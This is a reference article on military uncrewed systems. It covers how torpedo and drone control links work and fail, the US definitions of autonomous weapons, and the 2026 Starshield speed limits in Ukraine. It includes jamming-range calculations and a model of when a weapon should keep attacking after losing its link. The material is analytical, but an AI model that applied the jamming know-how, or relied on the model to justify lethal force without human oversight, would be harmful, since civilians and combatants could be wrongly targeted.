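# Onboard autonomy and continuous connectivity in military autonomous systems

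## What it means for a military machine to be connected or autonomous

Militaries operate aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and underwater weapons with no crew aboard. People still make the decisions that a crew would have made, but from elsewhere or in advance. An operator can send commands over a communications link during the mission, or planners and engineers can load instructions and software before launch and leave the machine to act on them. Many systems combine the two, and the combination can change partway through a mission.

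The link between a machine and its operator carries data in both directions. K-State Libraries' *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a textbook chapter on uncrewed aircraft, describes an uplink that carries the operator's commands and a downlink that returns data from the sensors, payload and flight systems. Aircraft use radio for both, either directly to a ground station or through a satellite. Radio travels poorly through seawater, so submarines steer some of their torpedoes through a cable that unwinds behind the weapon. The latest version of the British Spearfish torpedo uses optical fibre for this, according to the Royal Navy (2024).

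A wire-guided torpedo is a convenient example because it starts its run connected and may finish it alone. All classes of U.S. Navy submarine carry the MK 48. According to the manufacturer's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (Lockheed Martin, 2025), operators can guide the weapon in real time, updating its targeting and adjusting its path with information from the submarine's fire control system. If the wire fails, the torpedo switches to fully autonomous homing, steering toward a target with its own sonar.

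Naval sources confirm most of this. The U.S. Navy's *MK 48* fact file describes an acoustic-homing torpedo with its own sonar and digital guidance, but doesn't mention the wire. *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes a weapon that directs itself toward a ship or submarine using a targeting solution that an operator has developed. Captain Ralph Enos, the Navy's project officer for the Mk 48 from 1974 to 1977, calls a modern torpedo "in effect, an autonomous underwater vehicle". The explicit statement about a broken wire comes from the manufacturer. A history website, The Tides of History (2024), gives the same account and adds that the sonar then works from the last instructions the torpedo received.

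### Functions of a mission

A mission consists of several jobs: moving, navigating, sensing, choosing a target, using force and returning. The division of work between people and machines can differ from job to job. For the torpedo, it looks roughly like this.

| Function | Wire intact | Wire broken |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Onboard motor and steering | Onboard motor and steering |
| Navigating | Operator adjusts the path | Onboard guidance, starting from the last instructions |
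| Sensing | Torpedo's sonar and the submarine's sensors | Torpedo's sonar alone |
| Choosing a target | Operator, who can still change the choice | Operator's earlier choice, which the homing system must find or keep hold of |
| Using force | Crew launches; onboard fuze sets off the warhead | Onboard fuze; the crew can no longer send a command to stop |
| Returning | None: the weapon is expendable | None |

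The MK 48 torpedo's motor and fuze work without outside commands from the start. If its guidance wire breaks, the operator can no longer help it navigate, sense or choose a target, or call off the attack. Whether the MK 48 is autonomous therefore depends on which function and which moment is meant.

The National Research Council's *Uninhabited Air Vehicles* (2000), a study for the U.S. Air Force, reached much the same view about aircraft. It lists four degrees of autonomy: remotely piloted, semi-autonomous, quasi-independent, and completely autonomous once programmed. It also notes that for some vehicles the degree will vary with the segment of the mission, or with unforeseen events such as system failures and enemy action. The scale therefore describes a vehicle at one moment reasonably well, but is a poor label for its whole mission.

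Loose use of the word "autonomous" causes confusion. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the Russian V2U drone "fully autonomous" but also write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Both statements could be true if the V2U performs only some functions on its own, but readers can't tell from the label which ones.

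### Remote control, supervision and onboard autonomy

Each function can run in one of three control modes. Under remote control, a person makes the decisions in real time over the link. Under supervised operation, the vehicle acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With onboard autonomy, the vehicle performs the function without outside commands. One aircraft can use all three modes at once. For example, software may keep the wings level while a person supervises the aircraft as it follows a route, and the aircraft may fire a weapon only when an operator sends the command.

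Remote control is still the norm. CSIS reports that today's uncrewed systems need a continuous link to an operator to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. It also reports that a single strike by a small first-person-view drone, which the pilot flies through its camera, typically takes three to six people. Some individual functions have been automated, however, and in Ukraine automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine.

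American doctrine is moving toward human supervision of AI, at least on paper. Targeting guidance approved in April 2026 contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones, in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon has not published the document, and NDTV relays Bloomberg's reading of it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

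Supervision is a weaker safeguard than the word suggests. The National Research Council pointed out that a person can intervene only if designers have provided a way to do so and the person is paying attention. Its committee said that high automation bores the operators who are supposed to step in, makes them less vigilant, and gives them fewer cues. Supervision also needs a working link. If a wire-guided torpedo's wire breaks, the weapon becomes unsupervised without any change to its software.

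### Continuous, intermittent and prelaunch contact

How much contact a machine has is separate from how much it can do alone. With continuous connectivity, the channel stays open throughout the mission, so an operator can steer. With intermittent contact, as when an underwater vehicle surfaces to exchange messages, the operator can read reports and change the goals during each contact but cannot steer in between. If contact ends at launch, the mission plan has to contain everything people want the machine to do: the goals, their order, the branches and the limits.

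The National Research Council treated the ability to change a mission in flight as a separate attribute, which it called redirection. Its scale ranged from vehicles that fly a preprogrammed mission and allow little change to vehicles that an operator can easily send elsewhere.

Torpedoes show that contact and onboard ability can come in any combination. The older anti-ship torpedoes were very simple machines that had no contact after launch and could not detect the target. They ran at a set depth on a course held by a gyroscope. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of homing torpedoes, explains that those of the 1940s also ran without contact but used onboard controls to steer onto a target once they acquired it. According to the same history, the later Mk 45 had a wire but no homing, so it could not find its target if the wire broke. The MK 48 has both, which means that a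 machine in constant contact may still be doing most of its work alone.

The guidance wire is useful even on a torpedo that can home. The Tides of History says the wire makes the weapon immune to most decoys and countermeasures as long as the submarine stays in control. "Immune" is probably too strong, but the reasoning is sound, because the crew can compare what the torpedo's sonar picks up with what the submarine's sensors show and correct the torpedo if it turns toward the wrong source.

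### Fixed plans, branches and new plans

"Acting by itself" covers three kinds of onboard behaviour, and they differ a good deal in what people can know before launch.

The simplest form of autonomy is automatic execution of a fixed plan. The gyroscope torpedo, for example, ran the course that the crew had set, so a ship could escape by turning in time.

Choice among planned branches comes next. Engineers write several behaviours in advance, along with the conditions for switching between them, and sensors determine which condition holds. The MK 48 torpedo's switch from wire guidance to homing is one such branch. In its basic form, homing applies one fixed steering rule to changing sonar readings. The torpedo's path is not written in its instructions, because it depends on how the target moves, but homing does not produce a new sequence of goals. Lockheed Martin says the MK 48 has "decision-making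 algorithms", a phrase that could describe either a long list of branches or planning.

Making new plans on board is the most demanding form of autonomy, because the machine receives only a goal and its software must work out the steps. CSIS describes the aim as a system that plans its own route, navigates without satellite positioning, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. CSIS judges that no one has yet fielded this end-to-end ability.

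The distinction matters because it determines what a commander can check before launch. A person can read a fixed plan from beginning to end. If the plan has branches, a person can still list every behaviour, but the combinations multiply. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, situations. If software makes the plan during the mission, nobody can read the plan before launch. People can only examine the software and the limits it must stay within.

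### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

Definitions of autonomy in weapons concern only how a weapon chooses targets and uses force. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may track, identify and home in on them by itself. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means they are designed to let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

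Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. The U.S. Department of Defense treats a specific target group as a discrete set of objects, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and not a general class, such as one model of tank. An operator who orders an attack on three ships on the screen has selected the targets, but if the order is to attack any ship of a given type, the weapon selects them.

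Homing weapons that find their target only after launch are close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that maximize the probability that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are the ones the operator selected. This condition has little to do with the hardware, and it makes the classification depend partly on a forecast of where ships will be.

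The directive does not mention the MK 48, but its wording fairly clearly implies that the same torpedo, running the same software, could be treated in three ways depending on how a crew uses it. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually by wire. Once the wire breaks and the torpedo homes on the ship that the crew chose, it fits the definition of semi-autonomous. If the crew sent it to search an area and attack whatever vessel it found there, it would fit the definition of autonomous.

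Some lawyers regard this as a defect. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war center, criticizes the American definitions as imprecise because many existing weapons meet several of them, depending on the mode in which they operate. That is true, but it is a flaw only if the definitions are meant to put each weapon in a single category. For approvals, the department generally puts a weapon that has both modes through the review for autonomous weapons. The forecast just described is a harder problem, because a sound target selection can become a bad one when the target moves, even if the weapon's mode stays the same.

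The British Ministry of Defence used a stricter definition in 2011, describing autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction", according to an article from Air University, the U.S. Air Force's centre for professional education. Hardly any existing weapon would meet that definition, and a homing torpedo never would. The American definition does not require such understanding, and the Turkish outlet Anews notes that not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence. This reference uses the American definition as worded in 2023, which the president ordered the Pentagon to update in a June 2026 memorandum.

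### Verification and validation

People who hand decisions to a machine in advance need grounds for trusting what they have handed over. Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a plan or system meets its written specification, from validation, which shows that the specification describes what users need. The U.S. Department of Defense requires both for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but does not define them separately.

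Suppose a specification required a torpedo that loses its wire to keep to its last ordered course and home on the first large vessel it detects. Engineers could verify that the torpedo does this by breaking the wire in a thousand trials. The specification might still be wrong, because if a neutral freighter lay between the torpedo and the warship, a torpedo that met it would sink the freighter. Only someone who compared the specification with what commanders want would catch the mistake.

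A weapon can also fall short of its specification and still meet its users' needs. DOT&E reported in August 2023 that an updated version of the MK 48 torpedo was operationally effective and suitable, although its reliability had fallen below the Navy's requirements. Operational testing is not quite the same as validation, but it comes closer than a comparison with the specification to showing whether a weapon meets those needs.

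Enos writes that torpedoes are difficult to test realistically, and that the failure to do so in peacetime caused great difficulties for American and German submarines in the Second World War. Tests can only reproduce conditions that someone anticipated. The National Research Council listed a reduced ability to deal with unanticipated situations among the drawbacks of highly automated systems. An operator connected by wire is one remedy, but only while the wire is intact.

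This raises three practical questions that organize the rest of the subject. When should a commander rely on the link, and for which functions? If instructions must be loaded in advance, how can anyone check them before launch? And what should the machine do in a situation those instructions don't cover?

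## How communications links limit remote control and how they fail

A remote operator can control a vehicle only as well as the link allows. Signals take time to arrive, channels carry a limited amount of data, and radio has a limited range. An enemy can jam a signal or use it to locate the sender. Engineers can reduce each problem, but doing so often makes another worse.

### Delay

Radio travels at about 300,000 km/s, so the delay on a direct link of a few kilometres is too short to notice. The delay is much longer through a geostationary satellite, which stays about 35,800 km above one point on the equator. A signal travels at least 71,600 km up to the satellite and back down, which takes about 0.24 s. The operator therefore sees the vehicle as it was 0.24 s earlier, and a command takes another 0.24 s to reach it. Command and response together take about 0.48 s, plus the time computers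 need to compress and encrypt the data and the time the operator needs to react.

Radio barely works underwater, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 m/s, so a command sent over 15 km takes 10 s to arrive, and the reply takes another 10 s.

The table compares these travel times. The last column gives the distance a vehicle covers in that time at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a speed that both small drones and fast torpedoes can reach.

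| Channel | Command and response | Distance covered at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio, 10 km | 0.00007 s | 2 mm |
| Fibre-optic cable, 15 km | 0.00015 s | 4 mm |
| Satellite 550 km overhead | 0.007 s | 18 cm |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.48 s | 12 m |
| Sound in water, 15 km | 20 s | 500 m |

An error of twelve metres hardly matters for an aircraft following a route at high altitude, but it would make a drone diving at a truck miss. Delay also makes steering unstable, because an operator watching delayed video keeps turning after the vehicle has turned far enough, then has to correct the other way.

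A delay of 20 s rules out steering a torpedo by sound. An operator could still use sound to send it to a new search area, but a ship at 30 knots would move about 300 m in those 20 s. Sound also carries little data over long distances, because seawater absorbs the high frequencies that could carry more. A guidance wire avoids both problems, which is a good reason to accept the drawbacks of trailing one from a submarine.

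### Capacity

Commands need very little capacity. The National Research Council estimated in 2000 that about 50 kHz of bandwidth would be enough to control an aircraft from the ground or reprogram its payload. It added that in wartime the Air Force could use Milstar, a military satellite system with strong protection against jamming, although the channel carried only 2,400 bits per second.

Sending images requires a much faster link. In *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a RAND study for the U.S. Air Force, Ghashghai (2004) considered an aircraft sending a detailed radar image every 30 s. Each image has about 37 million pixels of 8 bits, or roughly 300 million bits, so the link must carry about 10 million bits per second. The Milstar channel would take about 34 hours to send one image.

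An operator on a low-bandwidth link can tell a vehicle where to go but cannot see its sensor images, though a person may still be able to supervise from short reports. Compression helps but lowers picture quality. Software on the aircraft can also select a few small areas that may contain a target and send only those. This saves a great deal of capacity, but the software then does part of the search, and the operator never sees what it left out.

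Vehicles on the same network share its capacity. In April 2025 the U.S. Navy tested several uncrewed boats that communicated through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. A Navy report found that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, which relays Reuters reporting. A successful test with one boat is therefore weak evidence that the network can support a fleet.

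The National Research Council concluded in 2000 that communications were not a limiting technology for uncrewed aircraft. Ghashghai broadly agreed four years later, though she expected the solutions to be expensive. Both assessed whether engineers could build adequate radios. In Ukraine, the harder problems have since come from enemy jamming and from the company and government that control the satellites.

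### Range

Radio at the frequencies that carry video travels in nearly straight lines. According to JED's *jamming efficacy of communications links* (2022), more transmitting power extends the range only if the two antennas can "see" each other. Over smooth ground, an operator with an antenna at ground level can reach a drone flying at a height of 100 m up to about 41 km away. A drone at 10 m drops below the radio horizon at about 13 km. Hills or buildings shorten both distances.

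Attack drones have to descend at the end of their flight. According to *Nejmodernější rušičky za miliony jsou k ničemu*, a popular Czech article on Centrum.cz, terrain and ground jammers often cut the video in the last tens of metres, leaving the pilot to steer almost blind. The article gives no source for this, but it is plausible because descending brings the drone closer to ground jammers and can put terrain between it and the pilot.

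Even with no obstacles in the way, the received power of a signal falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. This loss matters most when a jammer is also interfering with the receiver.

### Jamming

Jamming means transmitting radio energy that interferes with a wanted signal at the receiver. It works when the interference is so strong relative to that signal that the receiver can no longer recover it. The jammer does not have to break a code or imitate a command.

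The received powers follow from the free-space rule. Let the control transmitter have power P_S and stand at distance R_S from the vehicle, and let the jammer have power P_J at distance R_J. G_S and G_J describe how strongly each transmitting antenna concentrates its power toward the vehicle. G_R and G_R′ describe how sensitive the vehicle's antenna is toward the transmitter and toward the jammer. With wavelength λ, the signal power S and the jamming power J are:

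S = P_S G_S G_R (λ / 4πR_S)²

J = P_J G_J G_R′ (λ / 4πR_J)²

If both use the same frequency, the wavelength cancels when one divides J by S:

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (G_J G_R′ / G_S G_R) × (R_S / R_J)²

Suppose a 1 W transmitter controls a drone 10 km away, the jammer has 10 W, and all the antennas are equal. The receiver can tolerate interference 100 times as strong as its signal. Control fails at the distance where

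10 × (10 / R_J)² = 100

which gives R_J = 10/√10, or about 3.2 km. The drone can receive commands at any greater distance from the jammer, and loses them inside that circle.

Small changes in the assumptions move the boundary a long way.

| Change to the example | Control fails within |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 km |
| Operator 20 km away instead of 10 km | 6.3 km |
| Jammer of 100 W instead of 10 W | 10 km |
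| Vehicle's antenna 100 times less sensitive toward the jammer | 0.3 km |
| Receiver that needs a signal 10 times stronger than the interference | 100 km |

The example assumed a receiver that can tolerate interference 100 times stronger than the signal. The last row shows the result for a simple receiver, which needs a signal stronger than the interference. In free space, a 10 W jammer could defeat such a receiver from beyond the horizon. Tolerating the interference assumed in the example requires spread-spectrum transmission, in which the transmitter spreads its signal over a much wider band than the data need. The receiver uses the spreading pattern to recover the signal. A jammer without the pattern has to spread its power across the whole band or leave part of it clear.

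An attacking drone usually flies away from its operator and toward the jammer, so the signal fades as the interference grows. If the jammer in the example stood beside a target 10 km from the operator, a drone flying straight at it would lose its control link about 2.4 km short of the target. At 60 km/h, the drone would need more than two minutes to cover the remaining distance. Target lock can guide it the rest of the way only if the drone has already found the target.

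Terrain can increase or decrease the distance at which the link fails. A hill between the jammer and the drone weakens the jamming, while a hill between the operator and the drone weakens the control signal. Near the ground, reflections can make received power fall with roughly the fourth power of distance instead of the square. If that applied to both paths in the example, the failure distance would grow from 3.2 km to 5.6 km.

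Spreading a signal to protect it against jamming leaves less capacity for data. For example, according to Ghashghai, the American military's Common Data Link can drop from about 270 million to 10 million bits per second under jamming, and the slower signal then has about 25 times more margin against interference. A commander who plans on full-rate video may therefore lose picture quality long before losing the link.

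Directional antennas avoid that sacrifice. A transmitting antenna can concentrate power toward the vehicle, and a receiving antenna with many elements can create a blind spot, or null, in the direction of the jammer. Ghashghai reports that typical airborne systems of this kind reduced jamming by a further factor of 100 to one million, depending on the aircraft's motion, the number of antenna elements and the number of jammers. Weight was a serious obstacle in 2004, when an array with 250 elements weighed an estimated 45 pounds (20 kg), including its controller and power supply. Arrays have since shrunk enough for drones to carry them in satellite terminals, but the cheapest attack drones still use simple antennas.

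### Failure in one direction

A jammer affects a receiver, and a two-way link has a receiver at each end. *EW 102*, a textbook on electronic warfare, explains that an enemy has to jam the ground station to jam the downlink that carries a drone's data. Jamming aimed at the drone threatens the uplink instead.

Commands and video may also use different frequencies. Centrum.cz describes ordinary first-person-view drones that receive commands at 868 MHz, 915 MHz or 2.4 GHz and return video at 5.8 GHz. GSMinfo's *Дрони на оптоволокні*, a Ukrainian explainer on fibre-optic drones, notes that the operator can lose the picture, the controls or both, depending on which frequencies a jammer covers.

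An operator who loses only the downlink can still send commands but cannot see their effects. If only the uplink fails, the operator may see an attack clearly but be unable to stop it. A link failure can also be apparent at only one end, because the vehicle and the operator can each judge the link only by the signals they receive. A drone that still receives its operator's signals may not start its lost-link procedure, even if the operator's screen is blank. Confirmation messages can reveal the problem, but they also need a working channel.

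### How transmitting reveals a position

Every radio transmission gives an enemy a chance to detect and locate its source. Two receivers in different places can each take a bearing on the signal, and the transmitter lies where the bearings cross. These receivers emit nothing, so the operator gets no warning that anyone is listening.

The ground station is usually more exposed than the vehicle because it stays in one place. K-State Libraries describes interception as the data-link weakness most likely to cause human casualties, since an enemy who locates the station can attack its crew. Some missiles home in on radio emissions. The vehicle is also exposed, particularly if it hovers for a long time. People who detect its downlink may hide or stop what they are doing before the vehicle records anything useful.

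Ghashghai calculated that a receiver collecting energy for one second could detect a link carrying about one million bits per second from more than 100 km away. This held even if the transmitting antenna sent only a tenth as much power toward the receiver as a non-directional antenna would. The calculation assumes an unobstructed path and a sensitive receiver, so it describes what an enemy could achieve under good conditions, not what usually happens at the front.

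Short transmissions are harder to detect. In one of Ghashghai's cases, cutting the listening time from 10 seconds to 10 milliseconds meant that the signal had to be about 30 times stronger for the receiver to detect it. In free space, that shortens the detection range by a factor of more than five. Continuous video cannot fit into 10 milliseconds as brief commands can, so a vehicle under constant remote control gives an enemy much more signal to detect than one that transmits an occasional report.

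Defences against jamming don't necessarily prevent detection. Raising the power makes a signal harder to jam but easier to detect. Pointing an antenna null at a jammer protects the vehicle's receiver but doesn't hide its transmitter. Spread-spectrum transmission helps against both jamming and detection but reduces the link's capacity. Narrow beams also help if the antenna can keep them pointed away from enemy receivers, which is easier for high-altitude aircraft than for drones flying low over the front.

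### Relays

A relay shortens the distance the final signal has to travel. If another drone repeated the operator's commands from 2 km away with the same 1 W, the jammer in the earlier example would have to come within about 0.6 km of the vehicle. A high-flying relay can also send signals over hills that block the direct path.

A relayed link depends on every vehicle in the chain. Each relay has to receive the operator's signal, and an enemy can jam it, locate it or shoot it down. Ukrainian crews use networks of drones that pass signals to one another, but the equipment is expensive and the video often lags badly, according to *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Some crews instead use mobile phone networks, which work only in certain areas and are easier for Russian forces to jam than satellite links.

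### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass cable that unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio jammers cannot interfere with them. Neither the drone nor the pilot emits a radio signal that an enemy could locate, though an enemy can still see and hear the drone.

Russia first used fibre-optic drones at scale in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops entered the Kursk region and came to depend on a single supply road. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* credits the drones with helping to make the Ukrainian position untenable. The technology then spread along the front. Ukraine's army received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its logistics agency in 2025, GSMinfo reports, and by April 2026 that year's deliveries had passed 92% of that number.

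The Atlantic Council gives fiber-optic drones a range of over 30 km, and about 40 km for one Ukrainian model. A Russian officer quoted in TASS's *Russian fiber optic drones have operating range up to 50 km* claimed that some factory spools hold 50 km of cable, though he said 5 to 25 km was normal. TASS is Russian state media. A drone's reach is also shorter than its cable because turns and uneven routes use up some of the length, according to GSMinfo.

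A fiber-optic drone's battery may limit its range before its cable does. The Ukrainian company SkyForce has two models with 25 and 30 km of cable, according to UA.News' *SkyForce has introduced its new Cronus and Hera fiber-optic FPV drones*. Both cruise at 60 km/h, and they can fly for up to 24 and 28 minutes, respectively. By the company's figures, they would cover at most 24 and 28 km at that speed, slightly less than the length of their cables.

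Cable also takes up weight that could go to batteries or a warhead. GSMinfo describes a 1.4 kg spool that holds about 15 km of fibre. At the same weight per kilometre, 30 km would weigh about 2.8 kg, close to the 3 kg maximum payload that SkyForce gives for its larger drone. In RBC-Ukraine's *П'ять БПЛА на оптоволокні з одного пульту*, Illia Filimonov of the manufacturer 3DTech says that Italian fibre withstands bending better than the Chinese product and is lighter, which leaves room for a larger warhead.

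The cable can also catch on branches or buildings, sharp bends weaken the light it carries, and a break ends communication completely. Filimonov adds that cables can tangle when several drones launch together and that passing vehicles can damage cable lying on the ground. His company checks each line before launch to catch bad spools and connectors, but it cannot predict what the cable will snag on. None of these sources gives a breakage rate, so fibre's failure rate can't be compared with that of radio under jamming.

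The supply of fibre-optic cable has become another constraint. The price of good fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The founder of one Ukrainian drone company said the cable for a 30 km flight can cost nearly $1,000. China makes more than half of the world's fibre, and Russia buys it in large batches under direct agreements, while Ukrainian firms go through intermediaries. Some manufacturers have responded by returning to radio or fitting Starlink terminals, which cost about $300. The terminals save money and weight but make the drones dependent on a satellite operator.

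### Low-orbit satellites

A satellite terminal lets an operator control a drone far beyond the range of a ground antenna. Satellites in low orbit add little delay, and thousands of them can cover a front continuously. Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). An enemy would find it hard to destroy enough of them to end the service. Having many satellites offers less protection against a software fault or a decision by the provider, because either can affect every terminal at once.

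In August 2025, a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed U.S. Navy boats drifting off California and halted operations for almost an hour. Jeans (2026) reported the incident for Reuters in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, citing internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. Starlink problems had also disrupted other Navy tests. The boats were not under attack and could float until service returned, whereas aircraft would have needed somewhere to go.

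In late 2026, restrictions on a satellite service that was otherwise running disrupted Ukraine's drone links. Ukrainian forces guide many medium-range drones through Starshield, a military service that uses the Starlink satellites under American government contracts. On the night of October 14, terminals began losing their connection when drones flew too fast. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports cut-off speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, varying between units and types of drone. The threshold rose to 160 km/h the next day, but service remained unreliable.

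Kirill Lyukov, who heads drone technology at a Ukrainian foundation, told Militarnyi that ordinary Starlink terminals in the area already lost their connection at a little over 70 km/h, and that special military accounts were exempt. Some terminals may have temporarily lost this exemption, which could explain the lower speeds. Lyukov did not rule out a software fault, but the same 161 km/h limit later returned, so a fault is unlikely to explain the whole episode.

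Ukraine announced on October 24 that the service was working again. Its defence ministry said connections were stable above 400 km/h, according to Mint's *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal after week-long disruption*, and the defence minister confirmed the restoration in RFE/RL's *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*. On November 12, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that systematic limits of 161 km/h (100 mph) had returned along the entire front and in occupied territory, according to Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026). Mint reported later that month that the cap was still in place.

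Nobody has accepted responsibility. Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* recounts that American and Western officials told Reuters the October instruction came from inside the White House, and that President Trump denied giving it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the U.S. military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield, but the Wall Street Journal report in Mint says that Musk ordered the first restrictions. Whoever gave the order, a Ukrainian unit cannot remove the limit, and in October it received no warning.

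A speed cap can make remote control useless for some missions, even though it does not cut the link entirely. Russian jet-powered drones can exceed 400 km/h, so an interceptor limited to 160 km/h has little chance of catching one. Slower attack drones can still reach trucks and armoured vehicles, but Russian forces can shoot them down more easily. One pilot told Mint it often takes more drones to hit a target than before. Zelensky said some Russian strikes had got through because interceptors were too slow. These accounts come from people with an interest in having the cap lifted, and none includes a count of failed missions, but the effect they describe follows directly from the speeds.

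The effect is limited. Most of Ukraine's short-range drones use radio or fibre and do not need Starshield. Long-range strikes on refineries already use other methods because neither Starlink nor Starshield works over Russia. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* quotes an analyst who says drones with Starlink terminals lose their connection near the border and switch to alternatives, including mobile networks through Russian SIM cards.

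Replacing the service for medium-range drones is harder. Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield*, citing the Associated Press, reports that Ukraine has sought access to an aviation version of Starshield with no speed limit. That version costs much more and would leave the same provider in control. The European network OneWeb has far fewer satellites and more expensive terminals. HiSKY, an Israeli provider, works even inside Russia, but its equipment requires specialists during the mission, so crews are likely to reserve it for particularly valuable targets. Changing provider can also mean sending drones back to the factory, because many Ukrainian models come configured for SpaceX's services.

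## When onboard decisions are worth more than a remote operator

A commander who cannot rely on the link to a remote operator can let the vehicle make some decisions itself. Signal delay, jamming and satellite providers' policies then no longer affect those decisions. However, the vehicle has to carry more equipment, its software makes mistakes that a person might catch, and engineers have more to test.

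### What onboard autonomy costs

The cheapest attack drones need only a camera, a radio and simple flight electronics because a pilot on the ground interprets the images. If software does this instead, the drone needs a computer fast enough to process images in flight, and often more sensors.

Onboard computers add weight and use energy. For example, a small drone with a 100 watt-hour battery and motors that draw 200 W could fly for 30 minutes. A 20 W computer would shorten the flight to about 27 minutes, even if it weighed nothing. The same computer would halve the endurance of a slow underwater vehicle that cruises on 20 W.

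An enemy can also jam the radio signals that satellite positioning depends on. The vehicle can then fall back on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to estimate speed, then adds up the speeds to estimate position, so a constant error in acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of time. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the vehicle 18 m off after one minute and 1.8 km off after ten. Matching camera images to a stored map can correct the drift, but not over open water, where there is nothing to match.

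Recognition errors are more serious because they can direct force at the wrong thing. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military targets. If its software detects 90% of the targets and misidentifies 1% of the other vehicles as targets, it will report 9 real targets and about 10 false ones. More than half of its reports are wrong, although it classifies about 99% of the vehicles correctly. A person who checked the image for each report could reject many of the false ones, provided the link could carry the images.

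Showing that a weapon rarely makes wrongful attacks takes many trials. If it makes none in 59 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of wrongful attacks is below 5%. Showing a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a wrongful attack. Both results apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and testers may have to start again after a software update.

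The last drawback of operating without a link is that the operator cannot call off an attack if civilians approach the target or a ceasefire begins. The last chance to reconsider is the final contact before the attack, so the drawback becomes more serious as the time between the two increases.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the U.S. Army Cyber Institute, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, judged that the technologies already exist for a drone to keep working usefully without its operator, but that no single military system combines them. He imagines a reconnaissance drone cut off by jamming. It visits search areas that planners stored before launch, navigating by inertial sensors and camera, and looks for listed types of equipment. It then flies back toward where it lost the link until it can report what it found. The drone navigates and searches without the operator,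 but people still decide whether to fire.

### What it saves

Onboard autonomy reduces the large amount of staff time that remote control requires. A single strike by a small drone typically occupies three to six people. *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes larger aircraft that need a dedicated pilot and sensor operator, plus numerous analysts supporting them over the link. Flying ten times as many of these aircraft would require roughly ten times as many crews.

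Making decisions onboard removes the delay in communicating with a remote operator. No distant pilot could balance a quadcopter by adjusting its four motors separately, so a flight computer does this on even the simplest drones. The computer's mistakes are easy to detect in testing, and it needs little power.

Choosing a target is much less attractive to automate. Scenes vary more than engineers can reproduce in trials, a mistake can kill civilians, and an operator often has several seconds to decide. Following a target that a person has already chosen falls in between, because the software has less to work out but must do it when the link is most likely to fail.

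### A model of continuing or aborting

In a simple expected-value model, a vehicle is on its way to attack a target when the link fails, and it can either continue by itself or abort. A successful attack is worth 1, a wrongful attack is worth −c, and an attack that hits nothing or is aborted is worth 0. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Case | Success | Wrongful attack | Expected value |
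|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in control | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 − 0.01c |
| Vehicle continues alone | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 − 0.05c |
| Vehicle aborts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the link fails during a mission. A force that always aborts after a failure gets

(1 − p)(0.8 − 0.01c)

and a force that continues gets

(1 − p)(0.8 − 0.01c) + p(0.6 − 0.05c).

The difference is p(0.6 − 0.05c), which is positive when c is below 0.6/0.05 = 12. Continuing is therefore better as long as a wrongful attack is less than 12 times as bad as a success is good. The value of p affects the size of the difference but not its sign, so frequent jamming is not in itself a reason to let weapons continue alone, at least in this model.

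The threshold depends on what aborting saves. If a drone worth 0.2 returns when it aborts but destroys itself when it continues, the threshold falls to (0.6 − 0.2)/0.05 = 8. The threshold is also sensitive to the error rate, which is the hardest figure to measure. If the true rate were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the original threshold would be 6.

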